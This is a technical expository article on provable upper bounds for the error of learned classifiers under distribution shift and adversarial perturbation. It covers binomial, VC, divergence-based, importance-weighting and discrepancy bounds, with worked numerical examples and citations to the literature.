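# Upper bounds on the error probability of learned classifiers under distribution shift and adversarial perturbation

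## What a bound on error probability says

An upper bound on the error probability of a learned classifier is a number that its error rate will not exceed if certain assumptions about the data hold. A *classifier* is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a message, and returns one of a fixed list of labels. A *learned* classifier is one that an algorithm has fitted to labelled examples, and a *detector* is a classifier with two labels, flag and pass. Statisticians have known since the 1930s how to use the number of mistakes on a sample to bound the error rate in the population it came from. But people seldom use a classifier on exactly the population they tested it on. Inputs change with place and season (*distribution shift*), and someone who stands to make money from a mistake may alter an input to cause one (*adversarial perturbation*). A bound can still hold under such changes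 only if something restricts them, and the proofs differ mainly in which restriction they assume.

### The quantities

Write P for the *training distribution*, the probability distribution that produced the labelled examples, both the ones used for fitting and the ones held out for testing. Write Q for the *test distribution*, the distribution of the inputs, with their true labels, that the classifier meets in use. The names invite a confusion: held-out test examples come from P, not from Q. The *error* of a classifier h is the probability that its label differs from the true label y on a random input x:

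R_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y] for (x, y) drawn from P,

and R_Q(h) is the same probability for a draw from Q.

A detector with a low overall error rate can still miss many of the inputs it should flag. Its *miss rate* is its error rate on those inputs, and its *false-alarm rate* is its error rate on the inputs it should pass. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors on 10,000 inputs, an error rate of 1%. If only 500 of those inputs should have been flagged and all 100 errors were misses, the miss rate is 20%. Every bound below also applies to the miss rate, but is looser because it uses the 500 inputs instead of the 10,000.

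Distribution shift has two basic forms. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking input to label does not. For example, a bank that opens branches abroad sees a new mix of payments, but any given payment is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Under *concept shift*, the rule itself changes, as when thieves adopt a pattern of payments that used to be typical of honest customers. Real shifts often combine the two.

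The *perturbation set* U(x) contains every altered version of an input x that an opponent may submit, for example every image that differs from x by at most a few brightness levels in each pixel. The *robust error* is the probability, for a random x, that the classifier gives the wrong label to at least one member of U(x). When U(x) includes x itself, as it usually does, the robust error is at least as large as the error. The definition assumes that the permitted alterations don't change the true label, which is plausible for faint noise on a photograph but much less so for edits to a sentence.

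### A limit from held-out data

The bound that needs least goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives it in the form that suits classifiers. Fix a classifier whose true error p is unknown. If the m held-out examples are independent, each one is a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability p, so the number of errors follows the binomial distribution. The probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

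Bin(m, k, p) = Σ_{j=0..k} C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j),

where C(m, j) counts the ways to pick j examples out of m. This probability falls as p rises. The upper limit is the largest p for which it is still at least δ, a small failure probability that the tester sets in advance. The proof takes one step. For the true error to lie above the limit, the observed count must have fallen in the lowest part of its own distribution, a part with probability at most δ. The limit therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every classifier, whether it is a list of three rules or a network with a billion weights.

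The running example from here on is a detector that made 100 errors on 10,000 independent held-out inputs from P. With δ = 5%, the equation gives an upper limit of 1.18%. A detector with a true error of 1.18% would make 100 or fewer errors on such a sample only about one time in twenty. The textbook approximation k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/2m) is easier to handle in proofs but gives a looser limit of 2.2% on the same data. If the detector had made no errors, the exact limit would have been about ln(1/δ)/m, or 0.03%. Langford calls the exact version "essentially, perfectly tight" and warns against the common alternative of adding two standard deviations to the observed rate, which gives an interval of zero width when the test contains no errors.

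The 95% confidence level applies to the test procedure rather than to this particular detector. Over many repetitions of the test, at most one in twenty would produce a limit below the true error. A tester can also calculate beforehand how likely a detector with a given true error is to pass, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls certificate availability. Suppose the requirement is a limit of at most 1.2% from 10,000 inputs. A detector then passes if it makes at most 101 errors. One with a true error of 0.8% passes about 99% of the time, one with 1.0% about 57%, and one with 1.1% only about 21%, even though all three true error rates are below 1.2%.

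Langford calls the independence of the draws the "only unverifiable assumption" of his framework. He gives the example of weather forecasting, where neighbouring days resemble each other. If the 10,000 inputs were really 100 different messages, each copied 100 times, the 100 errors might all be copies of one message. One error in 100 draws supports a limit of 4.7%, four times the limit for 100 errors in 10,000 independent draws.

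The classifier must also be fixed before its builders see any of the held-out examples. A careful laboratory can enforce this through its procedures.

The theorem also assumes that Q equals P, though it doesn't state this separately. Langford uses one letter for both the distribution that generates the sample and the distribution over which he defines the error, so his notation can't express a change between test and use. The 1.18% is an upper bound on R_P, and it becomes a bound on R_Q only if the distribution in use is the same as the test distribution.

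### A classifier chosen after looking at the data

Suppose the developers had tried 1,000 detectors on the 10,000 inputs and kept the one with 100 errors. The binomial argument holds for each candidate separately, but the best of 1,000 results is probably partly due to luck. The *union bound* corrects for this, because the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each candidate a failure probability of δ/1,000 keeps the total at most δ and raises the limit for the chosen detector from 1.18% to about 1.45%. In the approximate formula, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(1/δ) + ln N for N candidates. The increase is modest for a short list, but N must count every candidate the developers could have picked.

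Most learning algorithms choose from an infinite set of classifiers. For example, a detector might compute a score for each input and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold t. There is one classifier for every real number t, so ln N is infinite. But on 10,000 inputs with distinct scores, the labelling depends only on how many scores exceed t, so the class can produce only 10,001 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings.

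Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this observation into a measure of capacity in 1971. The *VC dimension* of a class is the largest number d of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d = 1, because a single score can receive either label, depending on which side of it t falls, but no threshold flags the lower of two scores and passes the higher. Intervals on a line have dimension 2, and straight lines dividing a plane have dimension 3. The number of adjustable parameters does not reliably indicate the VC dimension. For example, classifiers that flag x when sin(θx) is positive have infinite VC dimension, although θ is their only parameter.

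A class of dimension d can label m inputs, for m at least d, in no more than (em/d)^d ways (the Sauer–Shelah lemma), which grows far more slowly than 2^m. That makes a union bound possible again. As Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand set out in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021), the classical proof first imagines a second, "ghost" sample from the same distribution and replaces the unknown true error by the error on that sample. It then pools the two samples and notes that any split of the pool into two halves was equally likely. For one fixed labelling of the pool, a random split rarely puts many errors in one half and few in the other. The union bound over the finitely many labellings finishes the argument. The usual result is a *uniform bound*, one that holds for every h in the class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

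R_P(h) ≤ (error of h on the m examples) + √( [d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)] / m ).

Here the m examples can be the same ones the algorithm used for fitting. For a threshold chosen using the 10,000 inputs of the running example, the added term is 3.9 percentage points and the bound is 4.9%, compared with 1.18% for a detector fixed beforehand. The bound rises to 64% at dimension d = 1,000 and passes 100% at about d = 3,600, where it becomes *vacuous*, meaning still valid but too large to be informative.

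Bounds based on counting parameters are often vacuous for modern deep networks, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Other techniques, such as PAC-Bayes, do better. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over classifiers and include a term for how far training has moved that distribution from one fixed in advance. But García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025) acknowledge in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* that the best such bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than those from an ordinary split into training and test data.

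The tightest recent figures support this, because they come from held-out data in another form. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a simple classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at 1.4%, where the measured error was 0.9%. The classifier uses features from a network pretrained on other pictures and labels each photograph by a vote among its nearest neighbours. The paper applies a binomial-type bound to about 10,000 photographs kept out of the vote, with a union bound over seven neighbourhood sizes. For a network trained from scratch on the same data, its best bound was 8 percentage points above the test error. The paper also reports bounds on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs used to study shift, but it computes them from labelled ImageNet-V2 images. In effect, Q replaced P, so these bounds do not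 cover a shift from P to Q.

Two words recur in theorems of this kind. A problem is *realizable* if some classifier in the class makes no errors at all, and a theorem is *agnostic* if it does not assume so. The difference shows in how fast the bound shrinks with more data. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie--Read Divergences* (2026) gives the sample sizes needed to come within ε of the best classifier in the class: proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case and to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore takes ten times the data in the one case and a hundred times in the other. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, joined the two with a learner whose error exceeds that of the best classifier, L*, by at most a constant times

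√( L*(d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n

on n examples, up to a fixed factor inside the logarithm. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

However, the constant is 2·10^8, so with d = 1, L* = 0 and δ = 5%, the bound drops below 100% only after about 1.6 billion examples. Leboeuf and colleagues make a similar point about an older theorem, which has a better growth rate than Vapnik's bound but becomes tighter only at sample sizes of around 10^335 times d. An optimal rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a bound is useful at 10,000 examples.

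### Who chooses the test inputs, and when

All of this concerns R_P. Saying anything about R_Q requires knowing where the inputs in use come from and whether they were determined before or after the classifier was trained.

In the mildest case, a process without aims, which theorists call nature, fixes Q before training. A hospital that buys a diagnostic classifier developed elsewhere has its own mix of patients, and that mix does not depend on the classifier's weak spots. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a similar point, that the true labelling rule is fixed and nobody chose it to make the learned classifier fail. They infer that a search for the most damaging rule within a rich enough class should find one at least as damaging as the true one. That remains an assumption, though a reasonable one when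 there is no opponent. The hospital can also collect unlabelled inputs from Q before it relies on the classifier.

Inputs can change naturally after training, without an adversary. No sample from the shifted distribution Q is available when the classifier is tested, so a bound computed then must rely on an assumption about how far the inputs will drift.

An opponent acts after the classifier is fixed and may know how it works. Suppose a random input x is drawn from P and the opponent can replace it only with a member of U(x). The opponent submits a member that the classifier gets wrong, if there is one. The relevant quantity is then the robust error, and the held-out test on unaltered inputs gives no upper bound on it. The running example is consistent with a robust error of 1% or of 100%, depending on how close the correctly labelled inputs are to ones that the detector mislabels.

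If an opponent can choose any distribution Q, no bound on R_Q below 100% is guaranteed to hold, however large the held-out sample and however small the error on it. Suppose P produces input *a* with probability 99% and input *b* with probability 1%, and the classifier is right on *a* and wrong on *b*. Then R_P is 1%, but a Q that always produces *b* has R_Q = 100%, even though the rule linking inputs to labels is unchanged. If concept shift is also allowed, even a classifier that is right on both inputs under P can have 100% error under Q, since Q could always produce *a* with its true label reversed. Rosenfeld and Garg state that bounding error under distribution shift is impossible without assumptions.

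In the same two-input example, a cap on how much probability moves may be enough to restore a bound on the error. If 5% of the traffic in deployment is aimed at *b* and the rest still follows P, the error is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%, about six times the error on P. Anyone who could justify the 5% cap could calculate this bound in advance.

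## Proofs that assume a limit on how much probabilities change

The 5% cap in the two-input example limits how much probability can move between P and Q. Several standard bounds have the same form but measure the movement differently. In each, the classifier's errors form a single event E, the set of all pairs (x, y) with h(x) ≠ y. Then R_P(h) = P(E) and R_Q(h) = Q(E), so the remaining step is to limit how much more probable one event can be under Q than under P. The VC dimension is not needed, because the held-out test has already limited P(E), to 1.18% in the running example (rounded here to 1.2%).

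### Three measures of change

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between P and Q in the probability of any event:

d_TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)|.

E is one of the events A, so R_Q ≤ R_P + d_TV, which completes the proof. In the running example, a distance of 0.1 raises the bound from 1.2% to 11.2%. In the two-input example, where the distance is 0.0495, the bound equals the error of 5.95%.

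Suppose instead that no outcome is more than B times as likely under Q as under P. Summing over the outcomes in E gives R_Q ≤ B × R_P, so with B = 5, an error probability of 1.2% under P becomes at most 6% under Q. This bound holds even though the total variation distance can be as large as 0.8 when B = 5. By comparison, a total variation distance of 0.1 allows the same 1.2% to become more than nine times as large. But when the error probability under P is 30%, a total variation distance of 0.1 gives the tighter bound of 40%, while B = 5 gives a vacuous 150%.

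The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(q/p) over draws from Q, where q and p are the probabilities (or densities) of the outcome under Q and P. Its unit is the nat. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (2025) lists among its standard facts: replacing each outcome by some function of it cannot increase the divergence. Here the function records only whether the classifier erred. That reduces P and Q to two biased coins, and

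R_Q ln(R_Q/R_P) + (1 − R_Q) ln((1 − R_Q)/(1 − R_P)) ≤ KL(Q‖P).

The left side grows as R_Q rises above R_P, so a binary search finds the largest R_Q that satisfies the inequality. With R_P = 1.2% and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the largest R_Q is 8.7%. At that value, the first term is 0.172 and the second is −0.072, which add up to 0.100.

Many papers instead use Pinsker's inequality, KL ≥ 2 d_TV², to bound the total variation distance. A divergence of 0.1 allows a distance of at most 0.224, and the bound becomes 23.6%. This bound is looser because Pinsker's inequality has to hold for every event, including those with probability near one half, which take the least divergence to shift. Raising an event's probability from 50% to 72.4% takes about 0.10 nats, but raising it from 1.2% to 23.6% takes about 0.51, five times the allowed divergence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection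 under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same comparison for ordinary held-out tests and finds that numerical inversion improves the bound most at small error rates.

The direction of the divergence matters too. If the budget of 0.1 nats applies to KL(P‖Q), the limit is 13.3% rather than 8.7%.

The reduction to two coins works for a whole family of divergences. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used it to build sets of candidate labels that contain the true label with a chosen probability for every Q within a given divergence of P. A one-dimensional search again gives the worst case. The total variation, ratio and inverted Kullback–Leibler bounds cannot be improved without knowing more about the shift, because for each bound, some Q attains it. That Q raises the probability of all errors by one factor and lowers that of all correct answers by another.

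### Reweighting the held-out errors

If we know how much likelier each input is under Q than under P, we can estimate the error on Q instead of assuming the worst case. Under covariate shift, *importance weighting* does this using only labelled examples from P. It gives each held-out input x the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), adds up the weights of the misclassified inputs, and divides the sum by m. The expected value of the result is exactly R_Q.

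Its weakness is variance. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the weights have mean 1 and variance d₂(Q‖P) − 1, where

d₂(Q‖P) = Σ_x Q(x)²/P(x).

The base-2 logarithm of d₂ is the *second-order Rényi divergence*. If no weight exceeds M, then for a fixed classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q ≤ (weighted error) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2 d₂ ln(1/δ)/m).

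With m = 10,000, δ = 5%, and both M and d₂ equal to 5, the added terms total 5.6 percentage points. This is hardly better than the 6% obtained by multiplying 1.2% by five, which doesn't require individual weights. A finer version of the theorem also uses the fact that errors are rare. This version gives a limit of about 2.1% when the weighted error is 1.2%, so knowing the weights can lower the limit considerably.

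Often no finite M exists. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog commentary, gives the example of two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.05. They are almost indistinguishable, with a total variation distance of 0.02, but their ratio grows without limit in the tail, so the bound with B fails altogether. The variance of the weights, however, is only 0.0025. That variance yields its own bound, because R_Q − R_P is the covariance between the weight and the error indicator, and so

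R_Q ≤ R_P + √(Var(w) × R_P(1 − R_P)).

For the two bell curves this takes 1.2% to about 1.7%.

Cortes and colleagues proved a uniform bound for unbounded weights with finite d₂, in which the error term shrinks as m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) gives detailed proofs of the underlying results. The constants are again large. For the same bell curves, a class of dimension 1 and 10,000 examples, the error term is 21 percentage points.

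When P is much narrower than Q, even the variance is infinite. For bell curves, d₂ is finite only if the standard deviation under P exceeds about 0.71 times that under Q. To test this, Cortes and colleagues trained linear classifiers on simulated points in the plane. At a ratio of 0.75 learning succeeded fairly quickly, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training points. A few points far from the centre carried nearly all the weight. Practitioners often cap such weights, but in the 0.75 experiment capping the largest 1% worsened the results.

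Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in a fairly general setting, reweighting needs about exp(KL(Q‖P)) samples to give accurate estimates, and that about this many are also enough. This requirement is negligible when the divergence is 0.1 nats, but at 20 nats it is about 485 million samples. It can be finite even when the variance of the weights is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that the divergence averages the logarithms of the weights, which reduces the effect of rare, very large weights, whereas the variance averages their squares.

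### A bound for black-box models

Many earlier certificates of performance under shift required a smooth model and a smooth measure of loss, which excludes a plain count of errors. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, removed that requirement by using the *Hellinger distance* H, defined by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p q),

with the sum over all outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. For a count of errors, the bound takes only two inputs, the error rate on P and a radius ρ that H may not exceed. For other bounded losses it also needs the variance of the loss and its maximum. Nobody has to look inside the network.

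The proof represents P as a vector whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities, and represents Q the same way. Both vectors have length 1 because the probabilities in each distribution add up to 1. Their inner product is 1 − H², so a limit on H limits the angle between them. A third vector is P's vector with the entries for all misclassified outcomes set to zero. The table of inner products among the three vectors, their *Gram matrix*, always has a determinant of at least zero. This condition is a quadratic inequality in the one unknown entry, the inner product of Q's vector with the third vector, so that entry must lie between the two roots. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts the lower root into a minimum accuracy under Q, and hence a maximum error.

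For a count of errors the result has a simple geometric form:

R_Q ≤ sin²( arcsin √R_P + arccos(1 − ρ²) ),

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √R_P. The first angle represents the error on P, and the second is the furthest that a shift of size ρ can rotate the vector. At ρ = 0.1, the running example goes from 1.2% to 6.2%. Inverting the Hellinger distance between two coins gives the same figure, so this bound too is the best possible for its budget.

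Weber and colleagues calculated certificates at 99% confidence for large networks on two image datasets, ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10, and two text datasets, Yelp (2,000 test examples) and SNLI (10,000 test examples). They describe the ImageNet certificates as the first non-vacuous certificates for shifted data at that scale. To test the certificates, they generated 100,000 random changes in the class frequencies of CIFAR-10 and Yelp. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, though well below the upper one. Random changes seldom produce the worst case, and the certificate also covers other kinds of shift with the same radius.

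In a second experiment, which came closer to the worst case, Weber and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicted the class perfectly in training, then mixed in a share of digits with the colours swapped. When that share is 10%, H is 0.23, and the formula limits the error of a classifier that makes no errors on the original digits to exactly 10%. A classifier that relies on colour alone reaches this limit because it gets every swapped digit wrong. Weber and colleagues found the certificates quite tight here, but they knew H because they had made the mixture themselves.

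### Whether data can establish the budget

All these theorems start from the size of the shift in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. If the true labels of 10% of inputs flip and the inputs' distribution stays the same, the total variation distance is zero between the input distributions but 0.1 between the joint distributions. If each input had only one possible label under P, both B and KL(Q‖P) are infinite, because Q produces input-label pairs that have zero probability under P. The distance between the input distributions equals the joint distance only under covariate shift. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift for this reason, and notes that the bound otherwise needs an additional term that cannot be identified from unlabelled test inputs.

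Without further assumptions, samples cannot give a useful upper limit even on the distance between the input distributions. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) considered procedures that take a sample from each of two distributions and return an upper limit on their total variation distance, valid with probability 1 − α whatever the distributions are. They proved that for continuous data any such procedure must return the useless limit 1 with probability at least 1 − α, even if P and Q are identical, inputs have a single dimension and samples are huge. No value repeats in continuous data, so two samples from one distribution could also have come from a pair of distributions concentrated on separate, finely interleaved sets of points. The result extends to the other measures, because a finite limit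 on B or KL, or a limit below 1 on H, would imply a total variation distance below 1.

Hore and Barber cite results for inputs that can take only a finite number K of values. Estimating the distance then takes well over K/log K samples, and even telling identical distributions from clearly different ones takes on the order of K^(2/3). For a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels, K is 2^100, so K^(2/3) is about 10^20 samples.

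Lower limits on the total variation distance are much easier to obtain. One can train a second classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, with equally many of each. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains that if this classifier's error rate is r, the distance is at least 1 − 2r. An error rate of 40% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.2. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) attaches confidence levels to such limits. Unlabelled data can thus refute a claim that the distance is at most 0.1 but cannot confirm it, because even if the second classifier does no better than chance, a better one might still tell the inputs apart.

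Hore and Barber avoid this problem by adding random noise to both samples before comparing them. The distance between the blurred distributions has useful upper limits, although they weaken as the dimension grows unless the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. But these limits apply to events defined on blurred inputs, and whether a classifier errs depends on the exact input. They bound R_Q only if we also assume that fine detail in the input doesn't affect the classifier's errors.

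A fixed limit on how much probabilities change is also a much stronger assumption in high dimension than it looks. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that bounding the density ratio limits how far the averages of the features can differ. Its setting is medical and social research, where treated and untreated groups must have comparable members. With 10,000 independent features of unit variance, B = 5 allows an average difference of at most 0.02 standard deviations per feature. A Hellinger radius of 0.1 is stricter still, allowing only 0.003 when the features are independent, normally distributed and all shift by the same amount. Strong correlation relaxes the constraint, so a photograph, whose pixels vary together, can change more than 10,000 independent measurements. But a new camera or a new hospital may easily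 produce a change that reaches the limit.

Estimating the ratio q/p with a classifier has the same difficulty. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that the method typically works when the divergence is below about 20 nats and is often severely inaccurate above that. In a one-dimensional toy problem, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. The divergences of independent features sum, so 10,000 features that contribute 0.01 nats each add up to 100 nats. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) still describes ratio estimation as hard to scale to distributions that are complicated and far apart.

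*Certify or Refuse* (2026) allows for error in the estimated weights. It sets aside part of the failure probability δ for the weights, widens the limit by a matching margin, and issues no certificate if the widened limit exceeds the target. This method is sound, but it still requires covariate shift and a valid bound on the estimation error. Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of budget a longstanding problem. They propose methods for estimating plausible future shifts and describe their approach as heuristic.

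### Shifts whose size is known

A budget is easiest to defend when only the class frequencies change. This is *label shift*: the inputs within each class keep their distribution, but one class becomes more common. A disease may spread, for example, without changing its symptoms. Weber and colleagues show that the Hellinger distance then depends only on the two lists of class frequencies, and the same holds for the other measures. Suppose the share of inputs that a detector should flag rises from 10% to 20%. Each measure gives a valid limit for this one shift:

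| Measure | Size of the shift | Limit on test error, from 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 11.2% |
| Hellinger distance | 0.10 | 6.2% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.044 nats | 5.7% |
| Variance of the weights | 0.11 | 4.8% |
| Largest ratio B | 2 | 2.4% |

All five bounds hold, so the smallest is the one to use. Separate error rates for the two classes can improve on it. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out inputs should have been flagged, and the 100 errors were 60 misses and 40 false alarms. With the 5% failure probability split equally between the two rates, the exact binomial upper limits are 7.7% for the miss rate and 0.6% for the false-alarm rate. If 20% of test inputs should be flagged, the test error is at most 0.2 × 7.7% + 0.8 × 0.6%, or about 2.0%. Even if the new class frequencies are unknown, the error is at most 7.7%. That guarantee would fail if the disease began to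 produce different symptoms or thieves changed their methods.

Known subgroups allow the same calculation. If a detector handles messages in several languages and only the mix of languages changes, its test error is a weighted average of the error rates for each language. The largest upper bound for any one language therefore holds for every mix. The operator can measure the mix without labeled messages, but the held-out test must include every group. Cortes and colleagues give the example of lenders, who see defaults only among the customers they accepted. Rejected applicants have probability zero under P, so no weight can make up for their absence.

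An operator can also limit the shift by controlling the traffic, which is one way to justify the 5% cap in the two-input example. If a new source may supply at most 5% of the inputs and the rest still follow P, the same calculation limits the error in the running example to about 6.1%. This bound doesn't assume covariate shift, and it holds even if an opponent writes every message from the new source. But the 6.1% is an average over all traffic, so the classifier may still be wrong on every input from that source.

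## Proofs that compare training and test inputs through a class of classifiers

The total variation distance compares P and Q on every event, including many that have no connection with any plausible classifier's mistakes. To study when a classifier trained on one distribution would work on another, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proposed counting only the differences between P and Q that classifiers in a chosen class can detect, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006). They developed the idea further in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For example, Hore and Barber's finely interleaved distributions have a total variation distance of 1, but the share of inputs above any threshold is almost the same for both, so threshold classifiers can barely distinguish them.

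### From divergence to discrepancy

Write ℋ for the chosen class. The *ℋ-divergence* is the largest difference between P and Q in the share of inputs that a member of ℋ flags:

d_ℋ(P, Q) = sup_{f in ℋ} |P(f flags x) − Q(f flags x)|.

Older papers define the divergence as twice this amount. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) note in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that it is zero for every P and Q if ℋ contains only the classifier that flags everything and the one that flags nothing. They also note that it equals the total variation distance between the input distributions if ℋ contains all classifiers.

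A classifier's error depends on where it disagrees with the true rule, not on how often it flags. The true rule is unknown, but if it belongs to ℋ, the errors of a classifier in ℋ form a region on which two members of ℋ disagree. The *symmetric-difference* version of the divergence therefore compares the probabilities of such regions:

d_ℋΔℋ(P, Q) = sup_{f, g in ℋ} |P(f ≠ g) − Q(f ≠ g)|.

For thresholds, these regions are the intervals between two thresholds. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the definition to other loss functions, such as those for predicting a quantity, and named the extended version the *discrepancy distance*.

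Only one classifier h is actually in use, and only an increase in disagreement can hurt it. Later work therefore fixes h and drops the absolute value. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, gives the resulting *discrepancy* as

disc_h(P, Q) = sup_{f in ℋ} [Q(h ≠ f) − P(h ≠ f)].

### The bound and its proof

Let f* be the member of ℋ with the smallest sum of training error and test error. That sum is the *joint error*, λ = R_P(f*) + R_Q(f*). For any classifier h,

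R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + λ + disc_h(P, Q).

The proof compares h with f* instead of with the true labels. If h is wrong on a test input, then either f* is wrong there too or the two classifiers disagree, so

R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(f*) + Q(h ≠ f*).

Since f* belongs to ℋ, the definition of the discrepancy gives

Q(h ≠ f*) ≤ P(h ≠ f*) + disc_h(P, Q).

Finally, if h and f* disagree on a training input, at least one of them is wrong, so

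P(h ≠ f*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(f*).

Substituting each line into the one before it gives the theorem. The proof doesn't assume covariate shift, and h need not belong to ℋ.

For an example, let P be uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and let ℋ be the class of thresholds. The true rule flags inputs above 0.3, and the detector has learned the threshold 0.35. It is wrong between 0.3 and 0.35, so R_P = 0.05. The joint error is 0 because the true rule is itself a threshold. The discrepancy is largest for a threshold of 1.5, which flags nothing and so disagrees with the detector on all of the test inputs and on 65% of the training inputs. That makes the discrepancy 0.35, and the bound is

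0.05 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.40.

The true test error is 0, because no test input lies between 0.3 and 0.35. The symmetric-difference version of the bound is even looser, at 0.55, because the interval from 1 to 1.5 has probability 1/2 under Q and 0 under P.

Much of the slack comes from the threshold at 1.5, which cannot be the true rule because it is wrong on 70% of the training inputs. If λ is known to be 0 and R_P to be exactly 0.05, the true threshold must be either 0.3 or 0.4, and in both cases the detector makes no errors on Q. This information doesn't tighten the theorem's bound, because the discrepancy doesn't depend on how well each f fits the training labels.

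The choice of ℋ is open. A larger class has a smaller joint error λ but a larger discrepancy. If ℋ contains every classifier and each input has one correct label, then under covariate shift λ is 0 and the theorem reduces to the total variation bound. In the running example, a class with a joint error of 2% and a discrepancy of 5% would give a limit of 1.2% + 2% + 5% = 8.2%.

### Estimating the discrepancy

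If ℋ has finite VC dimension, samples of continuous data can give a useful upper bound on the discrepancy, which they cannot do for the total variation distance. For a fixed h, the regions where h disagrees with members of ℋ have the same VC dimension as ℋ, so the uniform bound for VC classes applies to the unlabelled samples from P and from Q. With 10,000 inputs from each and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error is about 8 percentage points for a class of dimension 1 and about 50 points for a class of dimension 100. Mansour and colleagues replace the VC dimension with *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the observed sample and can give smaller allowances.

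Computing the discrepancy can also be difficult, because it requires finding the worst classifier in ℋ. For thresholds, sorting the inputs is enough. For neural networks, one trains a second network to disagree with h on test inputs and agree with it on training inputs, but training may not find the worst such network, so the estimate may be too low. According to Stavropoulos, estimating the discrepancy can be computationally intractable even for simple classes.

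### Why the joint error has to be assumed

Measuring the joint error λ requires labelled test inputs, because λ includes an error on Q. Anyone who has such inputs can test h directly. Five errors on 500 labelled inputs from Q, for example, limit R_Q(h) to about 2.1%, without using a discrepancy or a joint error. Moreover, showing by testing that λ is at most 2% requires finding a classifier with a test error of at most 2%, and that classifier could replace h. In practice, people assume that λ is small based on knowledge of the subject. This is reasonable, for instance, where experts reliably label both training and test inputs by the same signs and ℋ is rich enough to imitate them.

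Covariate shift alone does not make λ small. Suppose that in the threshold example the true rule flags inputs between 0.3 and 1 but passes those above 1. The rule is still the same for P and Q, and the labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs are unchanged, but the detector's test error is now 50%. The best threshold for the two distributions together has λ = 0.5, so the bound rises to 0.90.

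A tiny discrepancy alone does not guarantee a low test error. Among the thousand numbers 0.001, 0.002, …, 1.000, let P be uniform on the 500 with an even last digit and Q on the 500 with an odd one. Any interval contains almost equally many of each, so the discrepancy for thresholds is at most 0.2%. Suppose the true labels follow one of two rules. The first flags every number above 0.3. The second agrees with the first on numbers with an even last digit and reverses it on the others. A learner with labels from P and unlabelled inputs from Q receives the same data under both rules. Any classifier's test errors under the two rules add up to 100%, so no method can guarantee a test error below 50%. The joint error is 0 under the first rule and about 1 under the second.

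Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied which assumptions make learning possible from this kind of data. The assumptions they considered included a small distance between the input distributions and the existence of a classifier in the class with low error on both. Stavropoulos cites their work for the conclusion that a meaningful guarantee needs some control over the relation between training and test labels, and that λ is unavoidable in the worst case. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy avoids λ only by assuming that the true rule is no more damaging than the worst rule a search can find.

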